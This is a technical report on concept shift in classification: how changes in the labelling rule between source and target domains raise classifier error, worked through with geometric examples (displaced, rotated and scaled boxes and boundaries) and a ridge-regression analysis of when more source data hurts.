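# Concept shift between source and target domains: how it degrades classifiers and how synthetic benchmarks test it

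## Covariate shift and concept shift

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "ill" or "healthy" to a blood sample. Supervised learning trains a classifier on labeled examples and assumes that later inputs will come from the same source. Often they don't, as when a hospital fits a model to last year's patients and applies it to this year's, or a company collects data in one country and sells the product in another. Researchers call this mismatch dataset shift or distribution shift, and they classify it by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes ("covariate" means an input variable), but the rule that labels them stays the same. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes, so a classifier that learned the old rule perfectly is wrong wherever the two rules give different labels.

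### Two domains and two ways to factor them

The source domain is the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y that supplies the training examples. The target domain is the joint distribution on which the classifier has to work. Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier mislabels. Source error is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the source domain, and target error is the same probability for the target domain. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define source and target error as expected losses, ε_S(h) = E_S[ℓ(Y, h(X))] and ε_T(h) = E_T[ℓ(Y, h(X))], where h is the classifier and ℓ the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, these expected losses equal the two probabilities.

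Training error is a good estimate of source error if there is enough training data and the classifier has not just memorised it. Neither can be used to estimate target error without some assumption about how the two domains relate. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that learning a robust classifier is impossible without such an assumption.

Suppose a clinic tests for a condition with two blood markers, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A guideline counts a patient as positive when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The source patients fall evenly over the square of possible readings, so the boundary is a diagonal and half the patients are positive. There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

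P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). The first factorization describes drawing a patient's readings and then labelling them. The second describes drawing the diagnosis and then the readings that go with it. The concept is the labelling rule, P(Y|X). In the clinic, the readings determine the label, so the rule reduces to a function f(x). In settings where two patients with identical readings can have different labels, the rule must be expressed as a probability.

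*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, derives the three usual types of shift from these factorings. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a second branch of the clinic sees only patients with x₁ above 0.5. Three quarters of them are positive instead of half, but the diagonal is still the correct boundary.

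Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a third branch takes referrals, and 90% of its patients are positive, but the distribution of readings within each class is the same as elsewhere.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). If the health authority raises the guideline's threshold from 1 to 1.2 while the distribution of people's readings stays the same, everyone whose readings sum to between 1 and 1.2 changes label. This disagreement region between the old concept and the new covers 18% of the square, so a classifier with zero source error has a target error of 18%. The error comes from the new threshold, not from a flaw in the training data or the fitting. *Environment and Distribution Shift* lists real examples, including the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles, and the names Americans give to soft drinks, which vary by region.

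### Why covariate shift can still hurt

The Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, picks the more probable label at each x. It depends only on P(Y|X), so it stays the same under covariate shift. *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017) draws the same conclusion from the equality of the two conditional distributions. The classifier's error rate may still rise if the target inputs are concentrated in a region where the labels are almost equally probable, but no other classifier would do better there.

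Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, and by more on some inputs than on others. A misspecified model, which cannot represent the true rule, learns the approximation that works best where the source data are, and this may be a poor one elsewhere. A flexible model can represent the rule but has only a finite sample, and its predictions are more or less guesses where that sample is sparse. For this reason, *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) separates misspecification, a property of a model relative to the process that generates the data, from shift, a change in that process. Covariate shift does harm by moving inputs to regions where the model is weak, but concept shift can harm even a classifier that is optimal on the source.

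Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, found both weaknesses in simulations. They drew 20,000 source points from a standard Gaussian, then moved, stretched or rotated the Gaussian to produce 20,000 target points, without changing the labelling function. They trained five scikit-learn classifiers with default settings on the source points.

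In one two-feature experiment, the probability of the positive class is ½(1 + tanh(min(0, x₁) + 4x₂)). The best boundary is therefore flat along x₂ = 0 when x₁ is positive and sloped when x₁ is negative. Logistic regression is limited to one straight boundary, which tilts to fit both halves. The tilt causes few errors near the origin, but the gap between the tilted line and the flat boundary widens with distance. When Bayram and Ahmed moved the inputs three units along x₁, logistic regression lost 8.7% of its accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost 0.1%.

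Random forests lost about 2% accuracy or less in all twelve two-dimensional experiments. In four dimensions, with a labelling function built on a sine wave so that the classes alternate in bands, the forest's accuracy fell from 92% on source data to 65% after a combined translation, scaling and rotation. Bayram and Ahmed then split the input space by density. The forest still scored 92% where source inputs were at least as dense as target inputs, but 60% where they were sparser. With a smoother labelling function and the same transformation, its overall accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 93.0%, so sparse training data seem to matter most when the labelling function is complicated.

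The abstract reports degradation above 25% "in most cases" in the higher-dimensional experiments. For accuracy, this is true in only one of the six experiments, and only for three of the five classifiers in it. The other two, logistic regression and naive Bayes, were already at about 50% accuracy on source data and had no room to get worse. Ranking by degradation alone therefore makes naive Bayes look the most robust in an experiment where it had learned nothing. The experiments use small classical models, with no neural networks, on artificial data, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for anything in use today.

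The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. Each training example gets the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of target density to source density, so the fit concentrates on regions where target inputs are common. This would flatten the tilted line above. The method needs only unlabelled inputs from the target domain, but it fails where the source domain has no inputs, because the weight there is infinite. It also assumes that the source labels are still correct in the target domain. Under concept shift, weighting would only make the classifier fit the source domain's labelling rule more closely in the regions where target inputs are common.

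### The categories overlap

The clinic's referral branch, the earlier example of label shift, is also an example of covariate shift. Its patients have a different mix of readings, but P(Y|X) is unchanged because the guideline determines every label from the readings. *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the label shift and covariate shift assumptions can both hold when labels are deterministic.

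Once the classes overlap, label shift moves the boundary. Take a single feature, with negative cases following a Gaussian with mean −1 and positive cases a Gaussian with mean +1, both with variance 1. If a share π of all cases is positive, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x)] = log [π/(1−π)] + 2x

and the best boundary lies where the right-hand side is zero, at x = −½ log [π/(1−π)]. With π = 0.5 that is 0. With π = 0.9 it is −½ log 9, or about −1.10. Neither class looks any different from before, yet a case at x = 0, which used to be a coin flip, is now positive nine times in ten. P(X|Y) is the only one of the four factors that has stayed put.

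A classifier that keeps its boundary at 0 mislabels 15.9% of each class, so its error is 15.9% in both the source and target domains. Anyone who watches only the error rate will see no change, even though the best boundary for the target domain has an error of 7.0%.

Published papers sometimes get these relations wrong. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Since P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over P(X), it can change under that condition only if P(X) changes, so the definition describes a kind of covariate shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), the best-known attempt to standardize the terminology, makes the same mistake in its conclusion, although its earlier formal definition is correct.

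They also give an example in which covariate shift moves the best boundary, which is impossible because covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. The two classes centre on −1.5 and 1.5 in training and on −1.5 and 0.5 in use. If we assume equal class shares and a variance of 0.5, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5. But the probability that a case at x = 0 is positive also rises from 50% to 88%, so P(Y|X) has changed, even though the text stipulates that it stays the same. Their example of label shift is sound. Raising the positive class from 50% to 80%, with class means at −1.5 and 1.5, moves the boundary to about −0.23.

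Practical cases can be just as hard to classify. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had samples from patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it recruited university students as healthy controls. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift, which is accurate if blood alone determines who is ill. If it does not, P(Y|X) differs as well, because nearly everyone with an older man's blood in the startup's data is ill, whereas many of the men who would take the test are healthy.

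### The names in use

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that authors were using several names for the same thing and sometimes giving different things the same name. The terms they collected included "concept shift", "concept drift", "changing environments", "fracture points" and "population drift". They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, and they defined the kinds of shift according to the direction of causation. In an X→Y problem, the inputs cause the label. Their example is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem, the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

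In this scheme covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems, and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, only in Y→X problems. Concept shift has two definitions:

- in X→Y problems, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same;
- in Y→X problems, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same.

One example of concept shift keeps the inputs the same but changes the rule that labels them. The original rule separates the classes at a single threshold, zero, and the new rule labels a band around zero as positive.

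The second definition covers different cases. If the positive class in the example of two equally common Gaussian classes moves from +1 to +2, the best boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, and both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. This is concept shift if the feature is a symptom of the disease. If the feature is a cause of the disease, the same change belongs to a leftover category, in which both P(X) and P(Y|X) change and which Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve at the time. Thinking about causes helps in guessing which shift to expect. It helps less in naming a shift from the data, because two samples of inputs and labels are not enough by themselves to show which causes which.

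Later authors mostly leave causation out of their definitions, which differ in other ways. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* defines concept drift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Bayram and Ahmed reserve the term for cases where both change. In work on data streams, it can mean any change in the distribution over time, and a change in P(Y|X) is called "real concept drift". Nguyen and colleagues, defending their own narrower usage, note that some authors treat "concept shift" as a synonym for distribution shift. Chen and Xia write "Y|X shift", which is clearer than "conditional shift" because the latter could refer to a change in either P(Y|X) or P(X|Y).

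Statisticians tend to say "posterior drift", after the posterior probability P(Y|X). Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, define it as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged, and also assume that the more probable label at every x is the same in both domains. In their model case, crowdsourcing, experts might label a certain image correctly 95% of the time and paid volunteers 70% of the time. P(Y|X) differs between the two sets of labels, but the majority answer is the same, so a classifier that learned the volunteers' majority answers everywhere would also be optimal for the experts' labels. Under this assumption, P(Y|X) can change substantially without moving the decision boundary.

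Not all work on posterior drift assumes that the two domains share a decision boundary. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) models the difference between the domains with an added linear term, which can move the boundary. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) uses a separate name for the case where the best decision changes. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) studies "covariate shift with posterior drift", in which the inputs change as well.

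From here on, concept shift means any change in P(Y|X) between source and target, regardless of the causal direction between X and Y. It is pure when P(X) stays the same. Concept drift is concept shift that unfolds over time in a stream of data. Under these definitions, the Gaussian example with 90% positives is both label shift and concept shift, and the crowdsourcing case is a pure concept shift that does not harm a classifier with enough data. Comparing the two rules makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains, and Chen and Xia show that this condition is easy to violate.

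## How inversion, displacement, rotation and scaling produce errors

Under pure concept shift, P(X) is the same in both domains, so the source concept f_S and the target concept f_T can be compared on every input that occurs. Suppose for now that each concept gives every input exactly one label. The disagreement mass, D, summarises the comparison as the probability that an input falls in the disagreement region, where f_S(x) ≠ f_T(x). For the clinic's change of threshold, D is 18%.

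### The disagreement-mass rule

A classifier that reproduces f_S exactly has a target error of D. Most classifiers also make some mistakes on the source. For any classifier h,

D − ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ D + ε_S(h)

The upper limit holds because h can differ from f_T at an input only if h differs from f_S there or f_S differs from f_T. The lower limit holds because h must be wrong in at least one domain wherever the two concepts disagree, so D ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h).

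The upper limit is a special case of a bound for shifts of both kinds, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). Their bound on target error is the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over whichever domain makes it smaller. If P(X) is the same in both domains, the distance is zero and the average is D. Chen and Xia replace that average with a measure that pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the labels within each pair, so it still works when some inputs occur in only one domain. If the input distributions are identical and the pairing is not smoothed, each input is paired with itself and the measure also equals D.

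With two labels, target error also has an exact formula. Inside the disagreement region, a prediction that is wrong on the source is correct on the target, because there is only one other label. So target error equals D, minus the probability of source mistakes inside the region, plus the probability of source mistakes outside it.

Suppose one classifier in the clinic has learned a threshold of 1.03 and another a threshold of 0.97. Both have a source error of 3.0%, so source error alone cannot distinguish them. After the guideline moves to 1.2, the first has a target error of 15.0% and the second 21.0%, the two ends of the permitted range. With three or more labels, the range still holds but the exact formula does not, because a source mistake inside the region may also be a mistake on the target.

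More source data can shrink ε_S(h), and with it the width of the range, but the range stays centred on D.

### Noisy labels

Where labels are noisy, let η_S(x) and η_T(x) be the probability that Y = 1 at x in each domain, and let h(x) be 0 or 1. If h answers 1, it is wrong with probability 1 − η. If it answers 0, it is wrong with probability η. Between source and target, the error at x therefore changes by η_S(x) − η_T(x) where h answers 1, and by the negative of that where h answers 0. The factor 2h(x) − 1 is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so averaging over x gives

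ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = E[(η_S(x) − η_T(x))(2h(x) − 1)]

If every η is 0 or 1 and h equals f_S, the right-hand side is D.

Unlike D, this average can be negative. In the crowdsourcing example, a classifier that gives the majority answer has an error of 30% against the volunteers' labels and 5% against the experts', so the shift from volunteers to experts lowers its error by 25 percentage points. The opposite shift raises its error by the same amount, although no other classifier would do better on the volunteers' labels.

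Cai and Wei measure avoidable error by the excess risk, which is a classifier's target error minus that of the best possible target classifier. If a classifier is optimal on the source, then at each input where the best answer has changed, its answer is wrong more often than the new best answer by |2η_T(x) − 1|. Its excess risk is the average of this quantity over all target inputs, counting those where the best answer has not changed as zero.

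Reversing labels at random shows how far the two measures can diverge. If each noise-free label is reversed with probability ρ, the source-optimal classifier has a target error of ρ. At ρ = 25%, all of that error is unavoidable. At ρ = 60%, the best target classifier always predicts the opposite of the source-optimal one and has an error of 40%, so 20 of the 60 percentage points are avoidable. At ρ = 100%, all of the error is avoidable.

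A rise in error therefore doesn't always mean that a classifier needs replacing. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, make this point about systems that monitor a data stream and retrain when the error rises. A fixed model's error can change while the best model stays the same, for instance when the noise level changes. The best model can also change without affecting the fixed model's error. They prove that the error rises exactly when retraining would help, provided that the lowest achievable error is the same in both periods being compared and the training method finds a near-optimal model given enough data.

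Hinder and colleagues also ran experiments on eight synthetic and three real datasets, changing P(Y|X) in a controlled way while holding P(X) fixed. In the real datasets, they switched labels to produce this change. They trained eight kinds of classifier, from naive Bayes to random forests, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Accuracy fell significantly for every classifier on every dataset. The size of the drop depends on how many inputs change label, which can be calculated geometrically for simple shapes.

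### Moving and resizing a box

In this example, inputs are distributed uniformly over a unit cube, so the probability of an input landing in a region equals the region's volume. The positive cases are those inside a smaller box. In *Learn on Source, Refine on Target*, Segev, Harel and colleagues (2015) built a benchmark from random boxes that each fill a quarter of the cube. The figures below were calculated for this report, not taken from that paper, and use the simplest such box, a cube with sides of about 0.63 (the cube root of 0.25).

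Call the volume of the source box V_S, that of the target region V_T, and that of their overlap O. A source-only classifier that has learned the old box perfectly makes two kinds of mistake:

- false positives, inside the old box but outside the new region, with probability V_S − O;
- false negatives, inside the new region but outside the old box, with probability V_T − O.

Adding the two gives D = V_S + V_T − 2O. The table's values are for a transformed box that still fits inside the unit cube. The last column gives the error of a classifier that labels everything negative.

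| Change to the box | False positives | False negatives | Source-only error | Error of always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels inverted | 25.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Displaced by 0.1 along one axis | 4.0% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Displaced by 0.1 along two axes | 7.3% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 25.0% |
| Displaced by 0.1 along all three axes | 10.1% | 10.1% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Volume doubled around the old box | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
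| Volume halved within the old box | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Turned 45° about a central axis parallel to an edge | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 25.0% |

Displacement along one axis uncovers a slab 0.1 thick on one side of the old box and adds an equal slab on the other. The face of the box has an area of 0.63², or about 0.397, so each slab holds 4.0% of the inputs. If the box moves by δ along all three axes, the overlap is (0.63 − δ)³, which shrinks much faster. The number of features matters for the same reason. In ten dimensions, a box that fills a quarter of the unit cube has sides of 0.87, and moving it by 0.1 along every axis produces an error of 35.2%. (The move is also longer in a straight line, 0.32 instead of 0.17.)

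Doubling the volume moves each of the six faces outwards by only 0.08, but it changes the label of a quarter of all inputs. Everything the old classifier labels positive is still positive, but it misses half of the positive cases. If the volume is halved instead, the classifier finds every positive case, but half of the inputs it labels positive are negative.

The errors are one-sided like this only if one box contains the other. Suppose instead that the box shrinks towards a corner of the unit cube, with all coordinates multiplied by 0.79. A box that began at 0.1 on each axis now begins at 0.079, so it sticks out of the old one. The error rises from 12.5% to 15.5%, of which 1.5 points are false negatives. A scaling is defined partly by its fixed point, and scaling about any point other than the box's centre also displaces the box.

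Inversion causes the largest possible error and has the simplest repair, which is to reverse every prediction. The disagreement region is the whole space, so the exact formula becomes ε_T(h) = 1 − ε_S(h), and a classifier with lower error on the source has higher error on the target.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how preprocessing can cause an inversion that the original data did not contain. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is perfect in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1. The upper half is then positive in the source and the lower half in the target, so any classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%.

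### Comparison with a constant classifier

A classifier that always answers "negative" has an error rate of V_T, the share of positive cases in the target. The source-only classifier has an error rate of V_S + V_T − 2O, so the constant classifier does better whenever O is less than half of V_S. If the boxes have equal volume, this happens when they overlap by less than half their volume.

For the cube of volume 0.25, the source-only error reaches 25%, the same as the constant answer's, after a displacement of 0.13 along all three axes, 0.18 along two, or 0.31 along one. Moving the cube from one corner of the unit cube to the opposite corner displaces it by 0.37 along each axis and raises the source-only error to 46.5%, almost twice that of the constant answer. Halving the cube's volume instead gives both classifiers an error of 12.5%, although the source-only classifier finds every positive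 case and the constant answer finds none.

The comparison does not require boxes or noise-free labels. Changing a classifier's positive predictions to negative corrects each false positive and turns each true positive into an error. So always predicting "negative" has a lower error than the classifier if and only if fewer than half of the cases it labels positive are actually positive.

A source-only classifier that loses this comparison may still be useful. When two boxes of volume 0.25 overlap by exactly half, the old classifier finds half of the positive cases and wrongly flags one sixth of the negative ones. Its balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, is 33.3%, against 50% for any constant answer. The balanced error reaches 50% only when the overlap falls to 0.0625, the overlap of two independent events that each have a probability of 25%. This happens at a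 displacement of 0.23 along all three axes. For displacements between 0.13 and 0.23, whether the old classifier beats a constant answer therefore depends on whether its user measures overall error or balanced error.

### Moving a linear boundary

Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian and the positive cases are those with x₁ > 0. If the boundary moves to x₁ = 0.5, a classifier that keeps the old boundary misclassifies the inputs between 0 and 0.5, which make up 19.1% of the total. All of these errors are false positives. Adding more features does not change the error rate, because only the direction perpendicular to the boundary affects it.

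Moving a boundary the same distance produces less error where inputs are rarer. A move from 2 to 2.5 produces an error of only 1.7%, so distance is a poor guide to the error unless we also know how many inputs the boundary crosses.

*Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) gives a related result for every distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. If a linear boundary lies at distance t from the centre, the difference between the two class shares equals the probability that a point falls within t of the centre, measured perpendicular to the boundary. Moving the boundary from the centre to t mislabels half of that band. With t = 0.5, the band holds 38.3% of a Gaussian, and the positive share falls from 50% to 30.9%, a drop equal to D. A displaced box keeps a positive share of 25% however far it moves, so a check on class frequencies would detect the boundary's move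 but not the box's.

Noise reduces the effect of a small displacement. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) considers a classifier that was optimal for two Gaussian classes before both shifted by the same amount in the same direction. The classifier's error grows with the size of the shift along the line between the class means, whichever way the classes move along it.

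For classes with means −1 and +1 and variance 1, a move of 0.5 raises the error from 15.9% to 18.8%. The best boundary has moved by 0.5, as in the noise-free case, yet the avoidable error is 2.9 points instead of 19.1. Most inputs between the old boundary and the new one are close to coin flips, and a wrong answer to a coin flip costs little. A move of 1 raises the error to 26.1%, so doubling the distance multiplies the avoidable part by about 3.5. (This shift is not pure, because the inputs move with the classes.)

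How much protection noise gives depends on how many inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Cai and Wei limit the share of such inputs with a margin assumption, under which the probability that η_T(x) lies within t of ½ is at most C·t^α, where C and α are constants. A larger α allows fewer of these inputs.

### Rotation

If a linear boundary turns by an angle θ about the centre of an isotropic distribution, one that looks the same in every direction, the error is θ/180°. In the plane of rotation, the inputs that change label form two opposite wedges of angle θ, which together take up 2θ of the full 360°. The number of other features doesn't matter. A turn of 10° produces an error of 5.6%, 45° produces 25%, and 90° produces 50%. A turn of 180° swaps the positive and negative sides, which makes it an inversion. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) uses the same symmetry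 argument for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

The error also grows steadily with the angle. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses this in a proof for classification with several classes, where reducing the angle only shrinks the cone of inputs on which two linear rules disagree.

Rotating a boundary about a point other than the centre produces more error. For Gaussian inputs, *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that if one of two linear boundaries passes through the centre and the angle between them is θ, they disagree with probability at least θ/180°, wherever the other one lies. The minimum occurs when both pass through the centre. A rotation of 30° about the centre gives an error of 16.7%. If the rotated boundary also lies 0.5 from the centre, the error is 22.8%. This is well below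 35.8%, the sum of the errors from the rotation and the displacement separately, because the displacement restores the original labels of some inputs that the rotation relabels.

Few real distributions look the same in every direction. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) covers a wider family, the log-concave distributions, which includes Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. If the inputs have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, the probability that two boundaries through the centre classify an input differently is at least a constant times the angle between them. The proof uses a small disc around the centre in which the density never falls below a fixed level, and counts only the part of the wedges between the boundaries that lies inside the disc.

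That argument fails when the inputs form separate clusters with a gap between them, because the boundary can rotate within the gap without changing any case's label.

With a bounded shape, the error no longer has to grow with the angle. Take a square of area 0.25 in a unit square of inputs, and turn it about its own centre. The old and new squares overlap in an octagon, and the errors lie in eight small triangles. Four of them are old corners that are now negative, and four are new corners that are now positive. With s = sin θ and c = cos θ, the area of the octagon is 0.25 × 2/(1 + s + c) for angles up to 90°, so

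D = 0.5 × [1 − 2/(1 + s + c)]

This gives an error of 3.7% at 10°, which rises to a maximum of 8.6% at 45° and falls to zero at 90°. The cube in the table has the same error at 45° because its cross-section turns in the same way.

A long shape is more sensitive to rotation. A rectangle of the same area with sides of 0.83 and 0.30, turned by 90° about its centre, covers only 36% of the region it covered before. A classifier that still uses the old rectangle has an error of 32%, which is worse than always answering "negative". The angle alone is therefore a poor measure of how severe a shift is, and benchmarks that vary only the angle may mix easy cases with hard ones.

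### Where the errors fall and how confident they are

Many classifiers output a probability with each answer. In a linear model such as logistic regression, this confidence is 50% on the boundary and rises with distance from it. The source-only classifier keeps its old boundary, so its errors can be more confident the farther the disagreement region extends from that boundary.

After a small displacement, the errors lie in a thin strip beside the old boundary. After a rotation, they lie in a wedge that starts at the pivot and widens outwards. With a 10° rotation, an input one unit from the pivot can be misclassified only if it lies within 0.17 units of the old boundary, but at three units from the pivot the limit is 0.52. After an inversion, errors occur everywhere, including among the inputs that were easiest to classify.

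The following example, also original arithmetic, assumes Gaussian inputs, noise-free labels and a classifier whose confidence at distance d from its boundary is 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), which passes 80% at a distance of about 0.14. Moving the true boundary by 0.14 or rotating it by 10° produces an error rate of 5.6%. None of the errors after the displacement has a confidence above about 80%, compared with about 30% of the errors after the rotation and 89% after an inversion.

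If an organisation sent every case with a confidence below 80% to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see nearly all of the errors from the displacement, about 70% of those from the rotation and 11% of those from the inversion. The review would therefore catch very different shares of the errors from the two shifts with equal target errors.

Whether a displacement is small enough to avoid confident errors also depends on how quickly the classifier's confidence rises away from the boundary. With the formula above, moving the boundary by 0.05 produces errors with a confidence of at most 62%, but moving it by 0.5 produces errors with a confidence of up to 99.3%. A classifier trained on plenty of clean data tends to have a sharp boundary, so even a slight displacement can produce confident errors.

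### Transformations that change no decisions

Some transformations leave the concept unchanged. Examples include rotating a ball about its centre by any angle, or a square about its centre by 90°. Sliding a linear boundary along itself also has no effect. Neither does scaling about a point on the boundary, because it moves each input directly towards or away from that point and never across the boundary. D is zero in these cases, so an adaptation method can score well without adapting to anything.

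With noisy labels, scaling about a point on the decision boundary can change the label probabilities without changing the best decision for any input. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and the source probability of a positive label is η_S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Stretching this function by a factor of 2 about x = 0 gives the target probability η_T(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The best boundary stays at x = 0, but the probability of a positive label at x = 1 falls from 88% to 73%. The error of the best classifier rises from 16.9% to 28.3%, so retraining cannot restore the original accuracy.

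Whether this is harmless depends on how the output is used. If a doctor treats patients whose probability of illness exceeds 80%, the cut-off moves from x = 0.69 to x = 1.39, and a doctor relying on a model that still reports the old probabilities will treat everyone in between. Hinder and colleagues prove a general result for models that output probabilities, are measured by squared error, and are flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. If P(Y|X) changes at all over time, no single model of this kind can remain close to optimal throughout, even if the more probable label never changes.

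## When more source data helps and when it hurts

With more source data, a flexible classifier gets closer to the source concept, and under pure concept shift with noise-free labels its target error approaches D. After a severe shift, that can be worse than having no data, because always predicting the same class can produce fewer errors than a perfectly learned source concept. Nguyen and colleagues worked out exactly when more source data goes from helping to hurting in ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class.

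### Ridge regression when the coefficients change

In their model, an input x has P features drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The response is b_S·x plus noise in the source and b_T·x plus noise in the target, where b_S and b_T are lists of coefficients, one per feature. The inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so this is pure concept shift. Ridge regression fits coefficients b to N source examples by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖b‖², which pulls b towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to the value that works best on new source data. A practitioner could approximate this value by testing several on held-out source examples.

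They measure performance by the prediction risk, the expected squared difference between the prediction and b_T·x, which leaves out the unavoidable noise. Two numbers describe the shift:

- the alignment, cos θ = b_S·b_T / (‖b_S‖‖b_T‖), where θ is the angle between the old and new coefficients;
- the scaling factor, κ = ‖b_T‖/‖b_S‖.

If the features are independent and all have variance 1, the risk of any b is simply ‖b − b_T‖². With no data, the penalty sets every coefficient to zero and the risk is ‖b_T‖², or κ² in units of ‖b_S‖². With unlimited data, ridge regression recovers b_S exactly, and the risk in the same units is

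‖b_S − b_T‖²/‖b_S‖² = 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²

Unlimited data therefore beat no data if 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² < κ², which means κ cos θ > ½.

Comparing the two extremes is enough, because the risk never changes direction between them. Nguyen and colleagues derive an exact formula for the case where N and P both grow without limit at a fixed ratio. With the source-optimal penalty, it simplifies to

risk = κ² + s(1 − 2κ cos θ)

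where s is the share of the source coefficients that the fit has recovered, averaged over the noise. It rises from 0 to 1 as N/P grows. If κ cos θ is exactly ½, the bracket is zero and the amount of data makes no difference. Noisier source data slow the rise of s but leave the threshold where it is.

The table applies this formula to several shifts, assuming signal and noise have equal variance. The value of s is then 0.38 at one example per feature and 0.90 at ten.

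| Change to the coefficients | κ cos θ | No data | 1 example per feature | 10 examples per feature | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rotated by 30° | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Rotated by 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated by 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Reversed | −1 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 3.70 | 4.00 |
| Shrunk to 0.4 of their size | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

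After a 30° rotation, more data still help, but about a quarter of the original risk remains however many examples there are. At 90°, the source coefficients are useless for the target, and learning them doubles the risk. The last row may be less expected, since learning the source coefficients also raises the risk there even though the target coefficients point in the same direction. This happens because the source coefficients overshoot the target coefficients by 0.6, while coefficients of zero fall short by only 0.4.

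Nguyen and colleagues also consider a shift in which some features keep their coefficients and the other coefficients fall to zero. If the original coefficients are equal in size and a share q of them stays the same, κ and cos θ both equal √q, so κ cos θ = q. More source data then helps if more than half of the features keep their coefficients.

The harm depends on how the learner chooses its penalty. Multiplying the source coefficients by a constant c gives a risk of c² − 2cκ cos θ + κ², which is lowest at c = κ cos θ. After a 75° rotation with κ = 1, the full source coefficients have a risk of 1.48, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Shrinking them to 26% of their size lowers the risk to 0.93.

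*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves a much more general result. If λ is optimal for the target rather than the source, more examples per feature never increase the target risk, even when the relation between inputs and responses changes. The best λ can even be negative, which enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them. More source data therefore hurt a ridge learner only if λ is not tuned to the target, and tuning it requires labelled target data or some other knowledge of the shift.

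### Features with different variances

When features differ in variance, the risk can switch between rising and falling as data accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues study inputs where half of the features have a tenth of the variance of the other half, and each half carries half of the signal. Ridge regression learns the high-variance coefficients first, because the data contain little information about the effect of a feature that barely varies.

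More source data can first lower the target risk and then raise it. To simplify, suppose the model learns the coefficients of the high-variance features before it learns any of the low-variance ones. Suppose also that each group contributes half the variance of the source signal, which we take as the unit of risk, and that the low-variance features stop mattering in the target. With no data, the model misses the contribution of the high-variance features, so the risk is 0.5. Once it has learned their coefficients, the risk is 0. With more data, it also learns the low-variance coefficients, which are wrong for the target, and the risk rises back to 0.5.

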